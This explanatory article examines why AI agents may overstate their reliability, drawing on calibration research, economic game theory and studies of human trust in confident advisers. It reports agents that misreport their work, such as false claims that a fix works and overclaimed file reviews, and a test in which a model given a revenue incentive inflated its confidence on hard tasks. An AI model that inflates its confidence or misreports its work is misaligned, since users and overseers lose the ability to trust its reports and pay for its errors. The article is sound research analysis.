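# Commercial incentives for AI agents to overstate their own reliability

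## What does it mean for an AI agent to overstate its reliability?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps with the help of tools. While a chatbot can explain how to get a refund, an agent can look up the order, check it against the shop's policy and send the money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or messaging other agents. Firms now sell agents for programming, customer service, office administration and web browsing.

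An AI agent overstates its reliability when its behavior or reports imply a better chance of success than its results support. People give work to an agent so that they do not have to watch it, which means they rely on it to do the work, stop at the right moments, and report truthfully what it did. Vendors may benefit from overstatement, since an agent that sounds sure and seldom interrupts can look like a better product.

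### Escalation, calibration and overconfidence

An agent escalates when it stops to ask a question or hand a decision to a person instead of acting. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, in 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. These stops are visible, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent also chooses silently between acting and asking each time it runs a command, sends a reply or saves a change.

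An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the results. When it gives tasks an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. An agent is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the results justify. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. On 100 programming tasks, agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished code changes an average 73% chance of being correct. Only 35% were correct, so the agents were overconfident by 38 percentage points.

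Discrimination, a separate property, is how well the stated numbers distinguish the tasks an agent gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that states 80% for each of 100 tasks and completes 80 of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its numbers to pick out the 20 failures. Another agent might state 95% for every task it completes and 90% for every task it fails. Its numbers distinguish successes from failures perfectly, but if it fails half the tasks, it is also badly overconfident. Anyone with enough past results can correct the second agent's overconfidence by rescaling its numbers, but rescaling can't separate the first agent's successes from its failures because they all have the same number.

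### Who pays for a question, and who pays for an error

An AI agent can involve up to four parties. The model developer trains the underlying AI model, the vendor builds the agent on that model and sells it, the deploying company puts it to use, and the end user relies on what it does. HubSpot's Breeze involves all four. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, reports that Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and that HubSpot supplies templates, which businesses fill in to deploy agents for their own staff or customers. The same firm or person often has two of these roles. Anthropic both trains Claude and sells Claude Code, and a freelance programmer who uses Claude Code is both deployer and end user.

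Answering an agent's question takes time and attention, usually from an employee of the deploying company or the end user. The loss from an error can shift from one party to another. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel, and Moffatt bore the loss for more than a year. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal shifted the loss to the airline, ordering it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The tribunal did not name an outside supplier of the chatbot or assign any of the loss to one.

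A deploying company in Air Canada's position could try to recover the money from its vendor, but the contract often makes this difficult. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that vendors disclaim all liability for the accuracy of the output in most generative AI agreements. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* draws on a database of technology contracts and finds that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, but such caps are also common in ordinary online software contracts, at 81%. Warranties differ more, with 17% of the AI contracts promising that the product will perform as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of the ordinary ones. Some large buyers now push for liability that depends on outcomes, and Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* describes vendors as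 resisting but slowly making concessions. For now, the deploying company and the end user pay for most questions and most errors.

### Four places where overstatement can occur

An agent overstates its reliability most obviously when it gives too high a probability of success. Kaddour and colleagues open with an engineer who needs to repair a login service and asks how likely an agent is to succeed. The agent estimates 72% before any work, 78% midway and 92% once the code is finished. Another agent, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the repair fails. This single failure is weak evidence of overconfidence, because about one in twelve tasks given a 92% chance should fail even if the estimates are accurate. Showing a bias requires comparing the average estimate with the actual success rate over many tasks.

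An AI agent can overstate its reliability without giving a confidence score, by acting without asking. Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent, "Please refund the blue jacket," and the order contains two blue jackets at different prices. An agent that refunds the more expensive one without checking has treated a guess as certain, and the customer may never learn that there was a choice to make.

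An agent also overstates its reliability when it wrongly reports that its work is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. In 286 such cases, where a user challenged a report and the agent conceded the point, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the user's own reading and checking.

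Last, the vendor can overstate the agent's reliability in a published figure. A sales page might state that an agent resolves 80% of customer conversations, but count every customer who closed the window without asking for a person, including some who had given up. The figure can mislead buyers even if the agent said nothing false in any conversation. Buyers have little to check such a figure against. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found published capability benchmarks for nine and no information about third-party testing for 23.

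### Three different causes

An agent may be unable to judge its own work. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to assess finished code, the agents scored a correct piece above a faulty one between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing. The sample was small and the margins of error wide, but an agent this poor at telling correct code from faulty code would have little to disclose even if it were more candid.

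In other cases the agent has the information but leaves it out of its report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents a set of files to review and compared each final response with the agent's own log of what it had opened. When an agent had skipped files, they recorded an admission if the response disclosed the gap, an omission if it didn't mention the gap, and an overclaim if it asserted a complete review. The quality of a review is hard to judge, but the log shows whether a file was opened, and it is part of the text the agent is working from. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, which their definition doesn't require.

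It is not always clear whether an agent cannot judge its chances of success or can but does not report them. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success on programming and database tasks from the internal activity of three fairly small models. Their predictions were better than those of methods that rely on the models' visible output. So a network can carry information about its likely success that does not reach the user. But the researchers needed their own tools to extract that information, and their result does not show that the models could have put it into words.

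A vendor can overstate an agent's reliability even when the agent reports its own work accurately, for example by counting abandoned conversations as successes. It can also publish an accurate failure rate for an agent that is overconfident. But if the vendor counts a task as complete whenever the agent reports it complete, each false report inflates the published figure, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead. A new counting rule would correct that figure without improving the agent's judgment.

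### When an agent should ask

To call an agent too confident, one needs a standard for when it ought to have asked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive one from two costs. Let c_l be the cost of asking, mostly a person's time, and c_w the larger cost of a wrong action. Let p be the agent's true chance of being right. A correct action costs nothing, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking costs c_l every time. Asking is cheaper when

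c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, that is, when p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a question costs the user $5 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, so the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%.

The agent can only compare an estimate of p with the threshold. If that estimate is 0.15 too high, a true chance of 0.60 looks like 0.75, so the agent acts whenever its true chance is at least 0.60. At a true chance of 0.65, it saves its user a $5 question but exposes them to 0.35 × $20 = $7 in expected errors. An estimate that is 0.15 too low does comparable damage, because the agent then asks whenever its true chance is below 0.90.

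| True chance of being right | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Accurate estimate | Estimate 0.15 too high | Estimate 0.15 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $9 | $5 | asks | asks | asks |
| 0.65 | $7 | $5 | asks | acts, wasting $2 | asks |
| 0.85 | $3 | $5 | acts | acts | asks, wasting $2 |
| 0.95 | $1 | $5 | acts | acts | acts |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, overconfidence wastes an average of c_w × bias²/2 per task. That is 22.5 cents here, with a bias of 0.15, and doubling the bias to 0.30 quadruples the waste to 90 cents. All of the waste comes from tasks just below the threshold. With a bias of 0.15, the overconfident agent and the accurate one behave identically on the other 85% of tasks, which is one reason a moderate bias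 is hard to notice in daily use.

An agent that acts at 0.65 may be overconfident, or its estimate may be accurate and its threshold too low. The user loses the same $2 either way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju find that models vary widely in both the accuracy of their estimates and their thresholds, and that one does not predict the other. A vendor could therefore sell an agent that interrupts the user too rarely but never states an inflated probability.

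The formula also assumes that the costs are known and fixed, and that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which models a junior agent that can pass work up to a senior one, drops the second assumption. If the senior is right with probability q, the threshold at the last step falls to q − c_l/c_w. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold in the $5 and $20 example is 0.65 instead of 0.75, so the agent that acted at 0.65 has done no harm. Human helpers can also get worse as they answer more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces a feature that replaces most permission requests, reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many requests.

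### Asking too often is also a failure

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its caution. An agent that asked about everything would never be overconfident, but it would save nobody any work, and many of the questions agents do ask are poor ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test in which agents operate a computer for simulated users, the agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% no requirement at all. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude and its questions were more specific, yet it succeeded in 3% of sessions against Claude's 11%. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on precision, which falls when they ask needless questions, and recall, which falls when they fail to ask about a real gap. Claude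 Opus 4.6 scored 40% on precision and 49% on recall.

A fall in interruptions can therefore reflect real improvement. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These are a vendor's figures about its own employees, and they count interventions by people, not questions from the agent. But because success rose as interventions fell, they are evidence that the agent improved. Anthropic also reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, but it doesn't pair this figure with a measure of success, so the increase could come from a better agent or from one that merely stopped asking questions.

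When an agent asks fewer questions, either its true chance of success has risen past the 0.75 threshold or only its estimate has. To tell which has happened, users need to know how well the agent does on the tasks it used to escalate and now handles alone. A vendor that publishes only the drop in interruptions doesn't provide that information.

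## When does overstating confidence pay the vendor?

Overstating an agent's confidence pays the vendor when it brings in more work than the resulting failures drive away. Two ideas from economics, cheap talk and credence goods, help explain when this happens.

### Cheap talk and credence goods

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender, as when an agent says it is 90% sure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, such as "above 70%" instead of 83%, and the reports become more informative as the two parties' interests converge. A user wants to hand over only the tasks an agent is likely to get right, while a vendor that charges by the task wants the user to hand over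 all of them, so the theory predicts vague reports at best.

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after they have used it. A driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who still worry after paying that they bought an unnecessary repair, or one that never took place. Some of an agent's work is easy to check, such as whether a program starts. Other work is closer to a car repair. A user who asks for a review of 200 files can't easily tell whether the agent opened them all.

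### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this kind of theory to AI agents, in the easier case where the user finds out whether each delegated task succeeded. The game is between a user and an agent that keeps the fee, so the agent and the vendor are a single player.

In each of two rounds, the user has a task that is either easy or hard for the agent. The agent knows its chance of success and reports "high" or "low" confidence. The user then either delegates the task for a fee or does it alone, which takes more effort but always succeeds. The user pays the fee even if the agent fails, and learns nothing about the agent's performance from tasks they do themselves.

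Some agents are honest and always report the truth, while others are strategic and report whatever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning the share of tasks they find easy. The user can't see either trait, but starts with a belief about each and revises it after every report and result. When an agent reports "high" and fails, the user has to work out whether it was unlucky or overstated its chances.

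Let r be the value of a successful result, e the cost of doing the task oneself, f the agent's fee, and p the chance of success that the user infers from the report. Delegating is worth r × p − f on average, and doing the task oneself is worth r − e. The user therefore delegates when

p > 1 − (e − f)/r.

This has the same form as the escalation threshold of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. The extra cost of having a person do the work is e − f, and the cost of a failure is r. In their account the agent compares its own estimate with the threshold, whereas here the user makes the comparison, relying on the agent's report.

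### A worked example

Suppose a success is worth $100 to the user, doing the task themselves costs $40 in effort, and the agent charges $10. The user should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (40 − 10)/100 = 0.70. For this agent, 60% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks but only 40% of the hard ones.

If the agent reports honestly, the user delegates only the easy tasks. Each is worth 0.9 × $100 − $10 = $80 to the user, $20 more than the $60 from doing it alone. Averaged over all tasks, the user gains $12 and the agent earns $6.

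If the agent always reports "high" and the user believes it, the user delegates everything. A delegated hard task is worth 0.4 × $100 − $10 = $30 to the user, which is $30 less than they would get by doing it themselves. These losses average $12 across all tasks and cancel the user's gain from delegating the other tasks, while the vendor's earnings rise to $10 per task.

| When the agent reports "high" | Success rate after "high" | Agent's earnings per task | User's gain per task |
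|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks only | 90% | $6 | $12 |
| Easy tasks and half of the hard ones | 77.5% | $8 | $6 |
| All tasks | 70% | $10 | $0 |

The agent gains $4 per task at a cost of $12 to the user. The $8 difference is lost because the agent attempts hard tasks that the user would have done better.

Overstatement pays only as long as the user keeps acting on the reports. In this example, the agent's 70% success rate is exactly at the user's threshold for delegating. If only 50% of tasks were easy, an agent that always reported "high" would succeed 65% of the time. A user who knew what the agent was doing would stop delegating, and the agent would earn nothing, while an honest agent would earn $5 per task.

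Honest agents help sustain that trust, so a vendor that overstates can profit from their credibility. If the user believes half of all agents are honest, a "high" report is credible enough to act on when as few as 43% of tasks are easy. If the user believes none are honest, at least 60% of tasks must be easy.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which strategic agents report honestly. If they did, at least one side could gain by changing its behavior. This is easiest to see in the last round, when the agent has no future business to protect. It loses nothing by reporting "high" on a hard task, and it may earn the fee.

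Honesty is hard to sustain in the first round because users who believed every report would not recognize a lie. They would take "high" as proof that a task was easy, and because easy tasks also fail one time in ten, they would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then report "high" on a hard task without a failure damaging its reputation for honesty. If it reported "low", it would lose the fee and reveal that it found the task hard, which would lower the user's opinion of its ability.

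The proof assumes that in the last round the players don't settle on an outcome worse for both than another available equilibrium. Without this assumption, honest reporting can occur in the first round, but only in special cases where the agent earns the same whatever it reports.

### How reputation limits overstatement

How much a strategic agent overstates depends on how a failure would affect its reputation. Arghal and colleagues consider a user who delegates when the agent reports "high" but not when it reports "low", and ask how that user's trust would change if every strategic agent always reported "high". They divide reputations into three regions, which the table shows for the worked example.

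| Reputation | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure | Agent overstates on every hard task if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | survives | survives | always |
| Fragile | survives | lost | it values this fee at more than 60% of the next |
| Exposed | lost | lost | it values this fee more than the next |

An agent with a fragile reputation that overstates its confidence on a hard task earns $10 now and has a 60% chance of failing and losing the next $10 fee. If it values both fees equally, the $10 now outweighs the expected loss of $6. An agent with an exposed reputation loses the next fee even if it succeeds, because strategic agents always report "high", so the report itself counts against the agent.

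An agent that puts more weight on future business still overstates its confidence on some hard tasks. If it stopped completely, users would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and overstating would again do its reputation no harm. When its reputation is fragile, how often it overstates below the 60% mark depends on what the user believes about the agent, not on how much the agent values future business.

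The more honest a user believes an agent to be, the more likely they are to blame its failures on bad luck, so a good reputation gives a strategic agent more room to overstate its reliability. If the same holds for firms, a well-known vendor could get away with overstating more than a newcomer could, at least until its customers had seen enough failures to change their minds.

### When an agent understates its confidence

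An agent can avoid a damaging failure by discouraging the user from delegating a task, because the user then never sees how the agent would have done. But reporting "low" confidence on an easy task normally just loses the fee. It is profitable only if the user treats "low" as at least as good a sign as "high", which reverses the reports' intended meaning.

Arghal and colleagues show that understating confidence can benefit an agent only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. Honest agents always report "high" on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the report only if they outnumber them. Even then, strategic agents report "high" on some of their hard tasks, so they overstate as well as understate. Under the game's assumptions, a vendor therefore has a reason to make its agent sound modest only if buyers already distrust most agents.

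### What a language model did with the incentive

Arghal and colleagues tested how a real model would play by putting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in the agent's position. They instructed it to "maximize your total weighted payoff over 2 rounds" and offered it 0.10 each time the user delegated. They also told it that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and that a strategic agent's signal need not match its true chance of success. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success, which was either 85% or 15%. The researchers varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round to create 100 situations, and collected 4,000 responses. No people took part, and the prompt described a user who follows the game's delegation rule.

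The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It had the correct odds of success, so the overstatement can't have come from poor self-assessment. But the prompt gave it a revenue incentive to mislead and permission to do so. The result therefore shows only that a model can act on such an incentive, not that the agents on sale have one. Across five versions of the prompt, the rate of high-confidence reports on hard tasks ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main result comes from the version with the lowest rate.

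The model overstated less than the theory predicts. In situations where a strategic agent should always report "high", it did so on 72% of hard tasks. It seems to have reported honestly in the other cases because it underestimated the payoff from overstating, rather than out of scruples. When the payoffs it said it expected from the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time. But its forecasts were too pessimistic. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a "high" report, it put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. A model that understood its users better might overstate more.

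In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some several times, both with and without the game. The same comparison could help an auditor detect a bias toward confidence.

| | Asked plainly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
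| Mean confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but higher stated confidence accounts for only about a third of the increase. The rest came from worse answers, and the researchers could not establish why the game made them worse. In the game, the model stated a confidence of exactly 1.0 for 56% of its answers, so its stated confidence was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This fall in discrimination is clearer evidence of distorted reporting.

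### How much the user loses

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, given the model's behavior in the first experiment, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of the gains that honest agents would have provided. Lost information, which no user can recover, accounts for 71% of that loss. A user who knew how the agent chose its reports, and how common honest and able agents were, could avoid the other 29%.

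In the worked example with 50% easy tasks, an honest agent gives the user a gain of $10 per task compared with working alone. If the agent always reports "high", a trusting user delegates everything and loses $5 per task, while a wary user delegates nothing and breaks even. Wariness therefore avoids $5 of the $15 loss relative to an honest agent, but the user still misses the $10 gain because the reports no longer show which tasks are easy.

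More capable agents reduce the harm but do not eliminate it. In the calculation, able agents find 80% of tasks easy and the others find 20% easy. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all agents are able, the user loses 36% of the possible gains.

These percentages depend on the game as well as on the measured behavior. The researchers observed only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always report "high" in the second, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents behave like an able one. When they tested this assumption on a subset of situations with another version of the prompt, the less able agent overstated on hard tasks 11 percentage points less often.

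### How well the assumptions hold

Two rounds give the user almost no track record by which to judge the agent. Over 100 delegated tasks in the original worked example, an honest agent would fail about 10 times, and one that always reports "high" would fail about 30 times. Chance would rarely move either figure by more than 10, so a user who counted failures could tell the agents apart. If users threatened to leave after 20 failures, a vendor that cared about long-term business might do better by being honest. Arghal and colleagues treat the second round as a stand-in for all future business, but the users in their model respond only to their current beliefs about the agent, so they cannot make such a threat. The two-round result fits best where customers stay only briefly or nobody counts failures.

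Another assumption of the game is that the user pays for every attempt. Under a flat subscription, an extra task uses computing power and brings the vendor no fee, so the vendor profits from overstatement only if it helps win or keep subscribers. Charging only for successes weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. At $10 per success, a hard task in the worked example still earns the vendor $4 on average, so the vendor gains from taking it whenever an attempt costs less than $4 to run.

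In the game, the agent's only penalty for a failure is lost future business. This is close to current practice, since vendors commonly disclaim liability in AI contracts. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies senders who are directly penalized for false reports, and warranties or legal sanctions could penalize vendors in the same way.

The user in the game is short-sighted and never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. Real buyers can be more careful, and a company could try an agent on old tasks with known results before relying on it. But the game's user is better than real buyers at judging failures, because it notices every one and draws exactly the right conclusion from it. When an agent's work is a credence good, some failures go unnoticed and don't damage the vendor's reputation, so overstatement is safer for the vendor than it is in the game.

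The weakest assumption is that the agent pursues revenue. A real agent doesn't keep the fee, so the vendor's interest can affect the agent's reports only through training, instructions or product design. This can happen without anyone intending it. Arghal and colleagues point to earlier research in which training on human feedback made models manipulative or sycophantic. A vendor could also encourage overstatement deliberately. Results varied across prompts, and Arghal and colleagues warn that a provider could increase overstatement through system prompts, which are standing instructions that users never see.

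Finally, the agent in the game knows its true chance of success, whereas the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell correct code from faulty code. The vendor of such an agent must first decide whether to invest in improving the agent's judgment.

### Why a vendor may leave caution weak

*Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) offers a reason a vendor might choose not to overstate confidence. The paper considers two firms selling AI models that make two kinds of error. False positives are confident wrong answers, such as hallucinations, and false negatives are failures to answer when the model could have been right. For an agent, the equivalents are wrong actions and needless questions. Customers differ in which kind of error they mind more, and each buys from the firm with the lower sum of price and expected cost of errors.

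Suppose vendor A's agent acts wrongly in 20% of cases and asks needlessly in 20%, while vendor B's more cautious agent acts wrongly in 10% and asks needlessly in 30%. In Kumar's equilibrium, A's price is

(2 × A's lead on needless questions + B's lead on wrong actions) / 3.

Both leads are 0.10, so A and B each charge 0.10 and split the market equally. Prices are on a scale where 1 is the cost of an error to a customer who cares only about that kind of error. The table shows what happens if A lowers either error rate by five percentage points.

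| Change to vendor A's agent | A's price | A's market share | A's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 50% | 0.050 |
| Wrong actions fall from 20% to 15% | 0.083 | 56% | 0.046 |
| Needless questions fall from 20% to 15% | 0.133 | 53% | 0.071 |

Making its agent more careful wins A some customers but makes the two products more alike. The vendors then compete harder on price, and A's revenue falls by 7% even if the improvement costs nothing. Reducing needless questions makes the products more different and raises A's revenue by 42%. A vendor whose agent is weak on caution can therefore do best by leaving that weakness in place and having the agent ask even fewer questions. Customers as a whole would prefer the more careful agent, because both vendors' prices would fall.

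Overstating confidence pays only if the vendor is better than its rival on at least one kind of error. A vendor that is worse on both kinds earns nothing in Kumar's model and has good reason to improve. The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so a more careful agent can't attract people who currently avoid agents.

Kumar assumes that customers know both error rates, so the model explains why a vendor might neglect caution but not why it would lie about how cautious its agent is. If customers wrongly believed that A's rate of wrong actions was 15%, A's revenue would fall once both vendors had adjusted their prices, just as it does after a real improvement. Before the prices changed, the false belief would raise A's market share from 50% to 67% and its revenue by a third.

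## Do users and buyers reward an AI that sounds sure?

The user in *The Confidence Game* delegates whenever the reported confidence is high enough. Researchers have measured real people's responses in three ways: asking how much they trust an adviser or how useful they find it, observing whether they follow its advice, and letting them choose or pay for an adviser. A vendor can gain from each kind of response. Fees per task depend on how much users rely on an agent, while sales and renewals depend on what buyers choose. Ratings can affect sales, and they can also affect later models because developers use them to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training. A person can praise an adviser and ignore its advice, so a study of one response is weak evidence about the others.

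### Confident advisers sell more advice

The most direct evidence on buying comes from research on human advisers. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped the advisers sell. They were overconfident when each had a single customer and more so when they competed for customers, even when they differed in quality.

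Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, which quotes a New Scientist article, describes what seems to be one of these experiments. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. They bought advice from one of four other volunteers in each of eight rounds. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

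A company comparing AI vendors' sales pages is in a similar position, since it sees their claims before it sees any of their work. If the vendors respond as these advisers did, competition among many vendors will make overstatement worse.

Precise numbers can attract buyers even when nobody states a confidence level. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a game in which 163 people earned money by guessing the prices of items. They saw suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from audience members, and preferred to have those who gave more precise figures advise them in later rounds. An agent that reports an exact number when it has only a rough estimate may gain the same advantage.

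### People dislike "I am not sure" more than they dislike odds

An adviser can sound confident without claiming to be certain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated confidence from certainty in 11 studies, in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. In examples from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), some advisers said the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, some began the same forecast with "I am not sure," and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance.

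Participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability, a range of scores, or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. They did, however, dislike the word "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

Advice that expresses uncertainty can also be more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran studies in which participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, participants chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true value), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

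The agent that has to refund one of two blue jackets might therefore lose less goodwill by saying there's a 60% chance the customer means the cheaper one than by saying it isn't sure. But nobody can know who will win a baseball game, so even an expert can only offer odds. Users may be less forgiving when an agent gives odds on whether its own code works.

Some people distrust high confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* compares people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation left little room for doubt. Advisers who made several predictions could also appear more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more. An agent that can distinguish its likely successes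 from its likely failures varies its confidence too, so a buyer who sees many of its estimates might prefer it to an agent that always claims 95% confidence.

### Confidence backfires when errors are visible

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when people find out that a confident adviser was wrong. In the 2013 study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated weights from photographs. They made a first estimate, saw a fictional adviser's answer, revised their estimate and then learned the true weight. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Each adviser was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants later rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

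| Adviser | Credibility if always right | Credibility if always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Hesitant | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence added 0.33 points for an adviser who was right and subtracted 0.61 points for one who was wrong. Sah and colleagues describe a similar result from Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008), who used hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did less damage to that of a witness who had expressed doubt.

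Sah and colleagues also measured reliance, defined as how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's answer. Someone who starts at 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has moved 70% of the way. Participants moved 84% of the way with accurate advisers and 54% with inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

This changed when accuracy was harder to check. In a second experiment, 377 people worked through five photographs. Some received free feedback on their adviser's accuracy, some could buy that feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and some received none. A good estimate earned at most two tickets.

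| Feedback on accuracy | Distance covered, confident adviser | Distance covered, hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, participants followed confident advisers more closely, whether the advice was right or wrong, and rated them more credible. When participants had to pay for feedback, confident advisers still had more influence but were not rated clearly more credible, so ratings alone would not have shown this influence.

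Confidence also discouraged checking. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. People who never bought feedback covered 83% of the distance with a confident adviser and 42% with a hesitant one. Among those who did buy it, the figures were 67% and 68%. Buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways, but advisers were assigned at random, so the adviser's confidence caused the difference in checking.

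A vendor should profit most from an agent that sounds sure when the agent's work is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they receive it. A review of 200 files is an example. Sounding sure may also make users less likely to check the work.

### People assume that an AI is confident

People may see an AI as confident even when it hasn't said how sure it is. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 participants watched a person and a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident each seemed. The same rules generated both sets of choices, so the two performed equally well. Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46.

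The gap persisted without the pictures, when only the label differed, with 57 for "a computer algorithm" and 48 for another person. It was smaller, at 63 and 59, when the task was to say which of two countries had more people. There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

Participants' beliefs about an algorithm's ability explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. Both then got 65% right, but participants still rated the one that had done better earlier as more confident (59 compared with 55). A vendor's accuracy claims could similarly make later answers seem more confident.

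The effect extended to whether people followed advice. In another of the experiments, 52 people made their own choices and then received advice. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their answer about 30% of the time, and more often when it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants also judged faster choices to be more confident, so a vendor may make its agent seem surer by making it faster, without changing its output. But the gap between robot and person was largest at the start of the first experiment and narrowed as participants saw more choices, so experience may reduce it.

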